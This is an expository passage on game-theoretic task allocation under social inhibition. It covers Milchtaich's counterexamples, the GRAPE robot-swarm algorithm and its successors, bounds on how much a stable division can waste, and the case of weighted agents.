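Identical payoffs also guarantee that every sequence of improving moves ends, because of Rosenthal's potential function. The agents may even value the tasks differently, as long as company affects them all equally. Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, discusses payoffs of the form

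v_t(k) + b_{i,t},

where v_t(k) is the same for everybody and b_{i,t} is a constant that measures how much agent i likes task t. Adding each agent's constant for its current task to Rosenthal's sum gives a potential function, which again changes by exactly what the moving agent gains.

Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues showed in *Congestion games with player-specific constants* (2007) that the constants can also multiply the common part. If all the payoffs are positive, taking logarithms turns the products into sums without changing any agent's ranking. This covers the earlier example in which each agent's value for a task is divided by the number of agents on it.

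Neither form fits the three-agent game. On task 3, a companion lowers agent 1's utility by one point, or 60 per cent, but lowers agent 2's by only half a point, or 37.5 per cent. This difference lets agent 2 drive agent 1 away.

Ackermann and Röglin add a case in which every agent has just two tasks to choose from. Each agent can be drawn as a line between its two tasks. If the lines connect all the tasks without forming a closed loop, every sequence of best replies ends after at most 2m² moves, where m is the number of tasks. In such a game, one can replace the agents' different payoffs with common ones without changing any agent's ranking. The no-loop condition fails in Milchtaich's game, where the three lines form a triangle.

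### A bound that does not hold for every order

Jang and colleagues stated that their bound of n(n + 1)/2 moves also holds if the agents start in a random division. For three agents, the bound is six moves. But agents who start at (2, 1, 1) and follow the cycle can make a seventh.

Their argument for a random start also frees the agents one at a time, so at most it could show that some orders of moves are short. It does not fully show even this, because they claim that freeing the k-th agent leads to at most k moves without analyzing what happens after an agent fills the place the newly freed agent left.

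Two agents are enough for a counterexample. Suppose neither gets anything from sharing a task. Agent 1 likes task A best, then C, then B, while agent 2 likes C best, then B, then A. Agent 1 starts on B and agent 2 on A.

1. Agent 1 is freed first. Its favourite has an occupant, so it moves to C.
2. Agent 2 is freed and moves from A to B, because agent 1 is on C.
3. Agent 1 moves to A, which is now empty.
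4. Agent 2 moves to C, which agent 1 has just left.

That makes four moves, but the bound allows only three. Freeing agent 2 led to three moves instead of the claimed two. Milchtaich's bound has the extra factor r to account for such moves into vacated places.

If the agents can move in any order, the bound can fail even when everybody starts idle. A counterexample adds two agents to the three-agent game. Agent 4 wants to do task 3, but only alone. Agent 5 is happy to do task 3 in any group, and neither of them would do another task. Agents 1 and 2 now tolerate one more companion on task 3 than before, so they value doing it in a pair as much as doing it alone.

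All five agents start idle and take turns in the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3. Agents 4 and 5 go to task 3. Agent 1 finds its favourite task too crowded and takes task 2, agent 2 takes task 1, and agent 3 joins agent 2. On its next turn, agent 4 quits because agent 5 is also on task 3. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are now at (2, 1, 1) and task 3 has room, so they repeat the cycle forever. They pass the bound of 15 moves in the fifth round, although every agent has had its turns and always made its best response.

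Jang and colleagues' algorithm for robots uses random numbers to decide whose move counts. As long as every discontented robot keeps some minimum chance of moving next, Milchtaich's theorem applies and the robots settle with probability one, which is consistent with how quickly they settled in simulations. A designer who needs the guarantee of n(n + 1)/2 moves has to control the order of moves, as the existence proof does.

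## A robot swarm that divides its own tasks

In 2018, Jang and colleagues published GRAPE (Group Agent Partitioning and Placing Event), a method that applies the theorem about social inhibition to robots. They designed it for swarms of cheap, mass-produced robots that are too numerous for people to direct one by one. Operators supply a list of tasks, and the robots settle among themselves which task each will do.

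Nash stability suits such a swarm because a robot that prefers another group only has to announce its move. Under individual stability, it would also need the consent of the robots in that group, which takes more messages.

### Why a robot would prefer fewer companions

Robots have no tastes of their own, so the designer has to write their preferences. Social inhibition suits robots that get in each other's way, and also robots that split a reward. In GRAPE's simulations, k robots on task t earn a total reward W_t(k), which they share equally, and each subtracts its own cost of travelling there:

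u_i(t, k) = W_t(k)/k − c_{i,t}.

These utilities have social inhibition exactly when the reward per robot never rises with the size of the group. A fixed reward meets this condition, as does one that grows more slowly than the group. The reward for lifting a load that needs two robots does not, because the reward per robot rises when the second robot joins.

Jang and colleagues used two kinds of reward for a task with k robots. The first, W_max · (k/d) · e^(1 − k/d), peaks at W_max when k equals a desired number of robots, d. The second keeps growing, but by less with each added robot. If the first peaks at 60 with 15 robots and the second is 10 · log₂(k + 1), the rewards before travel costs are as follows.

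| Robots on the task | Peaked: total | Peaked: each | Growing: total | Growing: each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 60 | 4 | 40 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 44.1 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 1.7 |

Each robot would prefer to work alone, even on the peaked task, where the designer wants 15 robots. The group grows only because the other tasks fill up too.

### Many copies of one division

In the existence proof, agents move one at a time, but a swarm has no controller to assign turns. In GRAPE, every robot keeps its own copy of how the whole swarm is divided among tasks, together with a counter and a random stamp. At first, every copy assigns all the robots to the void task, and every counter is 0. Each robot then repeats three steps.

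1. If it has not yet checked its current copy, it looks for its best reply, assuming that the others stay where the copy puts them. If that is better than its present place, it enters the move in its copy, raises the counter by one and draws a new stamp between 0 and 1.
2. It sends its copy, counter and stamp to the robots it can reach, and receives theirs.
3. It keeps the copy with the highest counter, or the highest stamp if counters tie. If that copy came from another robot, it has to check again.

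The counter records how many moves have been made to a copy. All the robots can decide at once, but each surviving copy has changed by one move at a time.

Suppose the three agents from the earlier worked example are robots that can all communicate with each other. As before, each robot divides its value for a task by the number of robots working on it.

| Round | Moves the robots enter | Copy that wins |
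|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each robot puts itself on A | Robot 2's, by its stamp: 2 on A, the others idle |
| 2 | Robots 1 and 3 each put themselves on B | Robot 3's, by its stamp: 2 on A, 3 on B, 1 idle |
| 3 | Robot 1 joins robot 2 on A | Robot 1's, by its counter: 1 and 2 on A, 3 on B |
| 4 | None | The same |

The robots entered six moves and discarded three. If robot 1 had drawn the higher stamp in round 2, robot 3 would have joined robot 2 on A, and the swarm would have reached the other division possible when agents arrive one by one. The random stamps keep the robots from cycling forever, but they do not guarantee the bound of n(n + 1)/2 moves, for the reasons given in the previous section.

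### Simulated swarms

Jang and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each setting. They first tested 80, 160, 240 and 320 robots with 20 tasks, then 160 robots with 5 to 20 tasks. They scattered the tasks at random over a square kilometre and the robots over a smaller square inside it. On the full network, every robot received messages directly from every other. The sparse network had only the shortest set of links that connected all the robots, so with 320 robots a message might pass through about 92 links to cross the swarm.

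The number of moves per robot rose linearly with the number of robots, n, so the total grew with n², as in the bound. Jang and colleagues put the coefficient of n² at 0.0005 on the full network, far below the ½ in the bound. This coefficient can only describe the growth, since 0.0005 × 320² is 51 moves, too few to put 320 idle robots to work. The robots made fewer moves when there were more tasks, probably because they had more ways to avoid each other.

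The sparse network slowed the robots down. For every move, they needed another three or four rounds to pass messages along. They also made more moves, because robots in the middle of the network acted before messages from the far ends had reached them.

In a more realistic layout, 320 robots with five tasks could communicate with any robot within 50 metres. In three trials, they settled after 1,295 to 1,380 moves, which is about four moves per robot and less than 3 per cent of the bound of 51,360. The rounds spent only on passing messages equalled 20 to 30 per cent of the number of moves. In another test, up to 80 per cent of the robots, chosen afresh at each step, could neither decide nor communicate. The swarm took longer to settle but needed about as many moves.

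The simulations cover an easier case than the theorem does. Each robot's utility was a reward common to all robots minus its own travel cost, which is the form v_t(k) + b_{i,t} from the previous section. Such games have a potential function, so these robots would have stopped switching tasks whatever order they moved in. The simulations did not include robots like Milchtaich's three agents, which differ in how much crowding lowers their utility.

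The generated utilities also cannot show that social inhibition describes real work, because the formulas already include it. Testing whether 15 robots at a fire achieve six times as much as one would require experiments with real robots and fires. Jang and colleagues left the comparison with other methods for later.

### Robots and tasks that come and go

A swarm in the field loses robots and discovers new tasks. When one robot joins a settled swarm, the existence proof shows that the swarm settles again after at most one move per robot, counting the new one. If 80 robots joined a swarm of 160 one after another, the limit would add up to 16,040 moves.

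Jang and colleagues let 160 robots settle on ten tasks over a sparse network, then added or removed up to half of the robots or half of the tasks, again with 100 runs for each change. The number of extra moves was never much larger than the number of robots.

Adding more robots caused more moves. Losing robots caused fewer moves than adding them, and the number lost made no clear difference. When a robot is lost, the others on its task prefer the smaller group, and the only robots that move are those that would rather join that group than stay where they are. Removing a task caused more moves than adding one, because every robot on a removed task has to find another, while a new task attracts only some of the robots.

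### Tasks that need a minimum crew

Suppose a task needs at least R robots and a smaller group earns nothing. A robot assigned to that task gets 0 in a group of R − 1 and a positive payoff in a group of R. It therefore prefers the larger group, so social inhibition fails.

A Nash stable division still exists, but it may be useless. The robots can ignore every task that needs two or more of them and reach a stable division among the other tasks as before, since no robot gains by going to an ignored task alone. They are then stuck in the same way as the neighbours who like skat. GRAPE starts with every robot idle, so no robot would ever be the first to join a task that needs several.

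Jang and colleagues' remedy is to give the robots substitute utilities to follow while they decide. Up to the required crew size, the substitute utility may be any number that does not rise with the size of the group, as long as every robot i prefers a place in a required crew to a surplus place anywhere:

(t, R_t) ≻ᵢ (s, R_s + 1) for all tasks t and s.

Above the crew size the original utilities apply, and these must fall as the group grows. The substitute utilities then have social inhibition, so the robots have a Nash stable division. If there are enough robots for all the crews, every Nash stable division fills every crew. Suppose one crew were short. No other task would have a surplus robot, because that robot would rather fill the gap. No robot would be idle either, provided the substitute utilities are positive. The total number of robots would then be less than the crews need, which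 contradicts the assumption that there are enough.

In the paper's example, there are 100 robots and three tasks. Only the third task has a minimum, which is five robots, and every robot much prefers the first two tasks at any group size. Suppose that each robot in a group of k gets 300 − k on task 1 or task 2, and 50/k on task 3 if k is at least five. Outside the five required places on task 3, the most a robot can get is 299, for working alone on task 1 or task 2. The designer therefore sets the value of each required place slightly higher, at 300. Five robots now go to task 3, and the others split into 48 and 47.

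This division is stable under the substitute utilities but not under the original ones, which give each robot on task 3 only 10 but would give it 252 if it moved to the smaller of the other two groups. If one robot moved, the four left behind would get nothing.

This hardly matters for a single owner, because the robots follow their program and the owner wants all three tasks done. But Jang and colleagues also propose GRAPE for swarms that belong to different organisations. An organisation whose robots ended up on task 3 would have good reason to reprogram them.

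*Game-theoretical approach to heterogeneous multi-robot task assignment problem with minimum workload requirements* (Jang, Shin and Tsourdos, 2017) presents an earlier method that handles minimum workloads without any condition on group size. Each robot penalises returning to the group it chose before, which guarantees that the robots settle.

### Robots with different skills

GRAPE treats robots as interchangeable. *GRAPE-S* (Diehl and Adams, 2023) extends it to robots that can each provide several services, such as keeping watch from the air or searching a building. A task needs a certain number of robots for each service, and the team earns the task's value only if it has them all.

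While they decide, the robots follow a different reward. A robot that joins a task to provide a service gets

e^(1 − k/R),

where R is the number of robots the task needs for that service and k is the number providing it there. The reward is 1 when the crew is complete, higher when it is short and lower when it has too many. Every robot therefore prefers filling a gap to being surplus, just as with Jang and colleagues' substitute utilities. If each pairing of task and service counts as a separate task, the robots have social inhibition.

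They also have a potential function, because the reward for a place is the same for every robot able to fill it. Rosenthal's argument then guarantees that the moves end, whatever their order. This guarantee matters more for GRAPE-S than for GRAPE, because the argument from random order no longer applies. GRAPE-S replaces the random stamp with the time of the last change and, if necessary, the robot's number.

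In the largest distributed test, up to 500 simulated robots each ran on their own processor core. GRAPE-S found the best possible division in 495 of 500 trials, never fell below 96.7 per cent of the maximum value, and always finished within five minutes. When each robot had only one service, or all robots had the same services, a central simulation needed exactly one move per robot. This is expected because each newcomer picks the best place available, and the robots already there get the same reward and have the same alternatives, so they have no reason to leave either.

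When robots have different skills, one may be idle because the only job it can do is taken by another robot, which could do an unfilled job but gains nothing by moving. Diehl and Adams therefore added a step in which the idle robot takes over the job and the other robot moves to the unfilled one. This version, called Pair-GRAPE-S, found the best division of tasks in every trial.

That is not guaranteed in general, because sometimes three robots have to change places. Suppose three tasks need one robot each. Robot 1 can do tasks 1 and 2, robot 2 can do only task 1, and robot 3 can do tasks 2 and 3. If robot 1 is on task 1 and robot 3 is on task 2, robot 2 is idle and task 3 is empty. Robot 2 could replace robot 1, but robot 1 cannot do task 3, so robot 3 has to move to task 3 and robot 1 has to take over task 2.

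Every mission in these tests had exactly as many robots as it needed. With too few robots, social inhibition can leave tasks unfinished. If six robots face two tasks that need five each, the reward above splits them three and three, and neither task gets done. Five robots could have completed one task, but a robot would first have to leave its group of three for a larger group, which social inhibition discourages.

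A more immediate problem is the number of messages, since every robot repeatedly sends its copy of the whole division. With 500 robots in the distributed test, GRAPE-S sent roughly 50 to 120 gigabytes, far more than a temporary radio network in a disaster area could probably carry. A rival auction-based method sent less than half a gigabyte but often took more than half an hour, and with 500 robots and 250 tasks it never finished within the one-hour limit.

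### From social inhibition to potential functions

*Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (Pusalkar and Adams, 2026) reports simulations with 10,000 robots, compared with 320 in the main GRAPE experiments. Its method, LN-GRAPE-S, puts robots with identical skills under one leader. Only the leaders negotiate, and each sends its followers to tasks in batches. An earlier version, LeaderGRAPE-S, also had leaders, but the followers still chose their own tasks and had socially inhibited preferences.

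LN-GRAPE-S does not rely on social inhibition. The value of having c units of a skill on a task that requires s is c · e^(1 − c/s), which rises until c reaches s. A leader's utility is the amount its followers add to the sum of these values. Any gain in a leader's utility from changing its allocation raises the sum by the same amount, so the sum is a potential function and the leaders must eventually stop changing their allocations. The same argument holds for any shared total if each leader's utility is the amount its followers add to it, even if the total rewards larger groups.

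The trade-off is that the robots no longer choose their own tasks. A leader can divide its followers among many tasks, so the leaders are not playing a hedonic game in the strict sense, where each agent joins one group. Stability means only that no leader can gain by changing its allocation.

With 10,000 robots that had two skills each, the three methods compared as follows.

| Method | Time, 100 tasks | Messages, 100 tasks | Time, 5,000 tasks | Messages, 5,000 tasks |
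|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE-S | 6 h 2 min | 3,341 MB | 107 h 13 min | 5,706 MB |
| LeaderGRAPE-S | 57 min | 960 MB | 8 h 44 min | 960 MB |
| LN-GRAPE-S | 49 s | 0.6 MB | 24 h 30 min | 6.5 MB |

The times come from workstations that simulated the whole swarm centrally, with instant messages, so real robots computing in parallel could take much less time. LN-GRAPE-S is slow with 5,000 tasks because the groups are so small that batching saves little time. It also did worse in one setting, with 1,000 robots, ten tasks and two skills per robot, achieving 89.5 per cent of the possible value on average and 63 per cent at worst. In *Scalable Coalition Formation for Extremely Large Collectives*, Pusalkar (2026) lists regrouping after robot failures or new tasks as future work.

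Other successors also do not rely on social inhibition. *Game-theoretic Distributed Learning Approach for Heterogeneous-cost Task Allocation with Budget Constraints* (2024) uses a potential function for tasks with unequal costs. In *Distributed Hedonic Coalition Formation for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2021), each robot decides whether to join a team based on which robots are already in it, so its preferences are not anonymous and a condition on group size alone cannot guarantee stability.

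GRAPE is still in use. Lee, Gi and colleagues (2026), in *MATE-BT*, included it among four interchangeable methods for assigning robots to fires and victims in a simulated rescue mission. No method did best throughout, because the trade-off between finishing time and distance travelled changed with the scenario. They used an auction method instead for the mission tests with four physical robots.

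## How much a stable division can waste, and when half is guaranteed

A swarm's owner usually cares about the robots' total, or global, utility, but each robot in GRAPE considers only its own. The division they settle on can therefore be worse than the best one. In Milchtaich's three-agent game, for example, the two stable divisions have global utilities of 4 and 5. Jang and colleagues found a condition under which agents with social inhibition always reach at least half of the best possible global utility.

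### When newcomers never lower the total

Social utility is non-decreasing if a group's total utility never falls when an agent joins. If U_t(S) is the sum of the utilities of a set S of agents on task t, the condition is that

U_t(S) ≤ U_t(S ∪ {j})

for every task t, every set S and every agent j outside S. The newcomer's own utility has to make up for whatever the others lose. The condition fails for a task worth 6 to a lone agent, 4 each to two and 2 each to three, because the third agent gets 2 and costs the others 4, so the total falls from 8 to 6.

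This condition concerns efficiency and does not guarantee stability. The game of flight and pursuit satisfies it, because a task there yields 1 or 2 with one agent and 3 with both, but no division is Nash stable.

Social inhibition does not imply the condition either. In the worked example with tasks A and B, a group's total is the average of its members' values for the task. Agent 2 gets 20 when alone on A. Agent 3 values A at 10, so if agent 3 joins, the total falls to 15.

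Travel costs can also violate the condition. Under GRAPE's growing reward, 10 · log₂(k + 1) for k robots, a sixteenth robot raises the reward by about 0.9 but receives an equal share of about 2.6. If that robot was idle and its travel cost is 1.5, it gains about 1 by joining, while the group's social utility falls by about 0.6.

### The proof

Jang and colleagues proved that if agents have social inhibition and social utility is non-decreasing, the global utility V of every Nash stable division is at least half of the highest possible global utility V*. The proof keeps every agent in its place in the stable division. If an agent has a different task in the best division, the proof also adds a copy of that agent to that task.

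1. The overlaid groups have a total utility of at least V*. Each task has all the agents it has in the best division and perhaps some more, and additional agents never lower a group's total.
2. The originals together get at most V. Their groups are at least as large as in the stable division, and under social inhibition nobody benefits from that.
3. Each copy gets at most what its original gets in the stable division. The copy shares its task with at least the agents who are there in the stable division, so it gets no more than the original would get by moving there alone. Nash stability means that this move would not be a gain.

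Together, these steps give

V* ≤ V + (what the agents with copies get in the stable division) ≤ 2V.

The last inequality uses the void task. Every agent can do nothing and get 0, so no agent has negative utility in a stable division, and the total utility of the agents with copies is therefore at most V.

The middle expression can give a better guarantee than half, because the loss is at most the current utility of the agents who would have to change tasks to reach the best division. For instance, if those agents have a fifth of the current global utility, the stable division achieves at least five sixths of the maximum.

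Without social inhibition, non-decreasing social utility does not guarantee any positive fraction of the best global utility. If a task is worth 0 to an agent working alone and 5 to each agent in a pair, neither of two idle agents gains by starting it alone. Staying idle is therefore stable, with a global utility of 0 instead of 10.

### Vetta's theorem

Adrian Vetta had proved a similar result in 2002 for a broader class of games, in which the social utility need not be the sum of what the players get. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, restate its assumptions:

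- Each player gets at least the amount by which the social utility would fall if that player dropped out.
- The players together get no more than the social utility.
- The social utility is submodular, which means that the amount a player adds never rises as others join.

If the social utility also never falls when a player joins, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum.

The first two assumptions hold in the task model whenever agents have social inhibition and Vetta's social utility is the global utility. The agents' utilities add up to the global utility by definition. When an agent drops out, its former companions are no worse off, so the global utility falls by at most that agent's utility.

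The conditions that Jang and colleagues use do not imply submodularity. Suppose a task is worth 6 to an agent working alone and 3 to each agent in a group of two or three. The totals are 6, 6 and 9, so social inhibition holds and the total never falls. But the social utility is not submodular, because the third agent adds 3 while the second adds nothing. Each theorem therefore covers games that the other does not. Vetta's covers, for example, games where it matters who the other players are and games where players take several actions at once or choose at random.

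Vetta also showed that when social utility is submodular and non-decreasing, a Nash equilibrium achieves at least 1/(1 + c) of the maximum. Here c, the curvature, is the largest share of a player's contribution that other players' actions can remove. The guarantee is half if a contribution can vanish entirely (c = 1), and rises to at least three fifths if at least a third of every contribution always remains (c ≤ 2/3).

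### A stable division that wastes almost half

The two conditions cannot guarantee any fixed fraction above half. Suppose there are n agents, task A pays n in total, and n − 1 other tasks pay 1 each. Agents on the same task split its pay equally. A newcomer lowers the others' shares but never the total, so both conditions hold.

If all n agents do A, each gets 1 and would also get 1 by moving to another task, so the division is Nash stable, with a global utility of n. In the best division, one agent does A and the others each take a task of their own, for a total of 2n − 1. With ten agents, the stable division achieves 10 out of a possible 19, or 53 per cent. With 100 agents, it achieves 100 out of a possible 199.

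Choosing the best stable division helps little. With ten agents, the only other kind of stable division has nine on A and one elsewhere, for a total of 11. If the small tasks are worth 0.99 instead of 1, only the division with everybody on A is stable. It is also a strong Nash equilibrium, because any agent that left, alone or with others, would get at most 0.99. The agent left alone on A in the best division would get 10 and could easily compensate the other nine, but the model doesn't allow side payments.

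Cooperation within groups can help. Liu and colleagues studied groups of players who choose their actions jointly to maximise their group's total. Each group acts as a single player choosing several actions, so Vetta's guarantee of half still applies. Liu and colleagues also proved a bound based on the curvature of whole groups, at least as good as the bound for individuals.

The ten-agent example shows why. Suppose the small tasks pay 1 again and the agents belong to five pairs, each of which maximises its joint income. With everybody on A, a pair gets 2. If one member moves to a small task, that member gets 1 and the other gets 10/9 on A, so the pair gains slightly because the departure raises the income of the member who stays. The pairs stop making such moves when eight agents are on A and two are elsewhere. The total is then 12, compared with 10 or 11 when the agents act alone.

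### When newcomers can lower the total

Now suppose nine agents face a single task that gives each agent doing it a utility of 10 − p, where p is the number of agents doing it. Social inhibition still holds, but social utility is no longer non-decreasing.

| Agents on the task | Each gets | Total | Cost of the last arrival to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
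| 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

The total is highest with five agents on the task. A sixth agent gets 4 by joining and reduces the others' total by 5, but it still joins because it would get 0 for doing nothing. The remaining agents join for the same reason, since even the ninth gets 1. The only Nash stable division therefore has all nine agents on the task and a total of 9, which is 36 per cent of the maximum.

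The loss grows in larger versions of the game. With 99 agents and a payment of 100 − p, everybody joins and the total is 99, but if only 50 joined, the total would be 2,500. Social inhibition alone therefore guarantees no fixed share of the best global utility.

Jang and colleagues also give a bound that can be calculated for any particular Nash stable division, even when neither condition holds. The division achieves at least

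V/(V + λ)

of the maximum, where

λ = Σ_t max_{i,p} p · [u_i(t, p) − u_i(t, m_{i,t})].

Here m_{i,t} is the number of agents that would be on task t if agent i were there and every other agent kept its place in the stable division. The maximum is over all agents i and all group sizes p.

The bound holds because each agent in a Nash stable division gets at least what it would get by switching alone to the task it has in the best division. That may be less than it gets in the best division, because the group on that task may have a different size. The sum of these differences over all agents is at most λ, so V is at least V* − λ.

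In the game with nine agents, all nine are in the stable group and get 1 each. The expression to maximise, p · (10 − p − 1), reaches 20 when p is 4 or 5. The void task adds nothing, so λ is 20 and the bound is 9/29, or 31 per cent, compared with the true 36 per cent. Vetta's theorem has a version for totals that can fall, but here it guarantees only a global utility of at least −1.5. For the ten agents who all share task A, λ is 9 and the bound is 10/19, which is exactly what that division achieves.

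Calculating λ requires a stable division and every agent's utility function, but not the best division. After a swarm has divided, its owner can use λ to see how much it may have lost, but λ gives no guarantee beforehand.

Tasks with a minimum crew need a further correction, because the robots decide by substitute utilities. Jang and colleagues calculate the bound with the substitutes and multiply it by V/(V + δ), where V is the division's true global utility and δ is the amount by which the substitutes overstate it. In the earlier example with 100 robots and a third task that needs five, V is 24,037 and δ is 1,450. The bound is about 90 per cent and the correction about 94 per cent, so the division achieves at least 85 per cent of the maximum. In fact, no division that meets the minimum does better. The half guarantee would not apply even to the substitute utilities, because a sixth robot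 on the third task would cut that group's total from 1,500 to 50.

### What the simulations measured

Jang and colleagues compared GRAPE's divisions with the best possible ones by simulating 12 robots and three tasks in 100 random instances and searching every division. Each robot can take one of the three tasks or the void task, so there are 4^12 divisions, or about 16.8 million. With both the peaked and the growing rewards, the stable divisions were close to optimal in almost every instance.

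The peaked rewards violate the non-decreasing condition, so the half guarantee cannot explain this result. The explanation is probably how the researchers set the rewards. They made each task's desired number of robots proportional to its peak reward, and the desired numbers added up to the size of the swarm, apart from rounding. When every task has its desired number, all the robots therefore receive about the same reward, and a robot that switched tasks would push its new task over the desired number and receive less. This division earns the peak reward on every task, and it is stable if travel costs are small.

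A swarm too large for its tasks would do much worse. With three times the desired number of robots on every task, each task would yield only 41 per cent of its peak reward. The robots would still join, because their shares of the reward would still be positive, and again no robot would gain by switching tasks. Leaving two thirds of them idle would restore the full reward. The simulations did not include such a mismatch.

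With the growing rewards, putting some robots on the wrong task reduces the total only slightly. Suppose 12 robots choose between two tasks, which yield total rewards of 10 · log₂(k + 1) and 20 · log₂(k + 1) when k robots work on them, and travel does not reduce the reward. The robots settle with two on the first task and ten on the second, for a total of 85.0. The best split is four and eight, which yields 86.6. The stable division has half as many robots on the first task as the best split, but still achieves 98 per cent of the maximum.

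Exhaustive search is impossible for larger swarms, so for 80 to 320 robots Jang and colleagues calculated only the general bound. On average it stayed above 60 to 70 per cent, and it did not depend on whether the robots used the full or the sparse communication network. The true shares may have been higher. Jang and colleagues suggest that robots could find better divisions by considering joint moves, but each robot would then need to know who else was willing to move, which takes more messages and computation.

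### Good for the agents, bad for the work

Global utility counts what the agents get, which can differ greatly from the value of what they produce. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows this for an employer who splits a fixed budget equally among everyone who takes part. Suppose the budget is 1. Ten agents can take part at no cost, and each produces 0.01. An eleventh would produce 1,000 but has a cost of 0.2.

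If the ten take part, each is paid 0.1. The eleventh would be paid 1/11, less than its cost, so it stays out and the division is Nash stable. The agents' global utility is 1, the highest possible, because the whole budget reaches them and nobody bears a cost. But the ten produce a total value of only 0.1, while all eleven would produce 1,000.1. Since the eleventh agent's value could be any number, an equal split guarantees no fixed share of the value that could be produced. The employer could easily afford that agent by paying it more than the others.

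### Finding and checking good divisions

Even with social inhibition, deciding whether every agent can have a task it prefers to doing nothing is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed division, but no known algorithm always answers the question in polynomial time, and one exists only if P = NP. The problem is hard because agents tolerate different group sizes. If a task includes an agent that tolerates only a small group, most of the others can't join it, so each placement affects where the remaining agents can go.

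The agents' own moves don't solve this problem. Suppose agent 1 likes task B best but would also do task A, while agent 2 will do only task B, and only alone. If agent 1 is on B, agent 2 stays idle and neither wants to move. Both would have an acceptable task if agent 1 took A.

Maximising global utility is at least as hard as deciding whether all n agents can have an acceptable task. One can give each agent a utility of 1 for every acceptable combination of task and group size and −1 for every other. These utilities satisfy social inhibition, and the global utility can reach n if and only if every agent can have an acceptable task.

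A similar problem arises with weak Pareto optimality, which means that no other division makes every agent strictly better off. If everybody is idle, the division is weakly Pareto optimal exactly when no other division gives every agent a task it prefers to idleness. A fast general test for weak Pareto optimality would therefore also give a fast answer to the NP-complete question.

Finding a weakly Pareto optimal division is easy, however. Under social inhibition, we can put one agent alone on its favourite task and leave everybody else idle, because that agent can't do any better. Every strong Nash equilibrium is also weakly Pareto optimal, because no set of agents, including the set of all agents, can move in a way that benefits every member. If no agent is indifferent between options, an algorithm can find a fully Pareto optimal division in polynomial time.

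A Pareto optimal division can still have a low global utility. When all nine agents join the task that gives each of its p participants a utility of 10 − p, each gets 1, and nobody can do better unless somebody else quits and loses that 1. The division is therefore Pareto optimal, but its global utility is 9, when it would be 25 if only five agents took part.

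## Agents who take up unequal room or use several tasks at once

Social inhibition guarantees a Nash stable division only if all agents add equally to the crowding and each does one task at a time. The first condition fails in a car park shared by lorries and motorcycles, which take up different amounts of room, and the second fails when drivers need several roads for one trip.

### Three agents who avoid each other in a circle

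Milchtaich gave each agent a weight and made its utility depend on w, the total weight on its task, rather than on the number of agents there. In this example, agents 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −10 | 1/(15w) + 1/4 | 1/w |
| Agent 2 | −10 | 1/w − 3/20 | 1/w |
| Agent 3 | 2/(3w) | −10 | 1/w |

No agent's utility rises with w, so the agents have social inhibition in terms of weight. Agents 1 and 2 each choose between tasks 2 and 3, and agent 3 chooses between tasks 1 and 3.

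| Agent choosing | Others on task 3 | Utility on task 3 | Utility on its other task | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.000 | 0.272 | task 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.317 | task 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.272 | task 2 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.167 | 0.317 | task 2 |
| 2 | none | 0.500 | 0.183 | task 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.183 | task 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.350 | task 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.167 | 0.350 | task 2 |
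| 3 | none | 0.333 | 0.222 | task 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.222 | task 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.222 | task 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.167 | 0.222 | task 1 |

Agent 1 wants to be on task 3 exactly when agent 3 is not, agent 2 exactly when agent 1 is not, and agent 3 exactly when agent 2 is not. No division is Nash stable, because these preferences cannot all be satisfied at once. If agent 1 is on task 3, agent 2 stays away, so agent 3 joins, and agent 1 then wants to leave. If agent 1 is not on task 3, agent 2 joins, so agent 3 stays away, and agent 1 then wants to join.

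A random order of moves doesn't help here, although it did in the unweighted game with three agents. Whenever one or two agents are on task 3, exactly one agent wants to move, and the moves form a cycle of six. If all three agents or none are on task 3, any best reply leads into the cycle.

Letting agents veto newcomers would stop this. If each agent has its own task and agent 1 is on task 3, only agent 3 wants to move, and agent 1 would refuse to admit agent 3. That division is individually stable and core stable.

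### Where the one-at-a-time proof breaks

In the proof for equal agents, a newcomer increases a task's size by one, and the next departure returns that task to its old size. With unequal weights, the departing agent may be lighter or heavier than the newcomer, so the task's total weight may not return to its old value.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 arrive first, and agent 1 settles on task 3 and agent 2 on task 2. Agent 3 then joins task 3 and raises the weight there from 1 to 4. Agent 1 leaves for task 2, but the weight on task 3 falls only to 3. Agent 1's arrival causes agent 2 to move from task 2 to task 3, which raises the weight there to 5.

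Agent 3 chose task 3 when the weight there was 4. If the agents were equal, the task could not become more crowded than that during the rest of the chain, so agent 3 would never move again. Here the weight rises to 5, and agent 3 then prefers task 1, so it moves a second time and the chain goes on forever.

### When unequal weights do no harm

Milchtaich found three cases in which a stable division always exists despite unequal weights.

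With two agents, each agent is either alone on a task or shares it with the other, so it faces only two possible weights on that task. We can treat its utilities at those weights as its utilities for groups of one and two, so the original theorem applies.

With two tasks, every sequence of improving moves ends, by the same argument as for equal agents. Doing nothing again counts as a task if any agent might choose it. In the three-agent game, agent 3 is always alone on task 1 and gets 2/9 there. Subtracting 2/9 from agent 3's utilities turns task 1 into the void task without changing agent 3's preferences, so a stable division may not exist even with only two real tasks and the void task.

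The third case is identical payoff functions, where all agents on a task get the same utility and would get the same on any other task with the same total weight. When an agent moves, it harms only the agents already on its new task. They now get what the mover gets, which is more than the mover had before. So if we list all the utilities from lowest to highest, the first entry that changes goes up. This means no division of agents among tasks can recur, so the moves must end.

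*The Equilibrium Existence Problem in Finite Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2006) describes a quick way to reach a stable division in this case. Agents choose in order from heaviest to lightest, and each takes its best option. Nobody has to move again, because if a newcomer has no reason to leave its task, neither does any heavier agent there, which gets the same utility and would crowd any other task even more.

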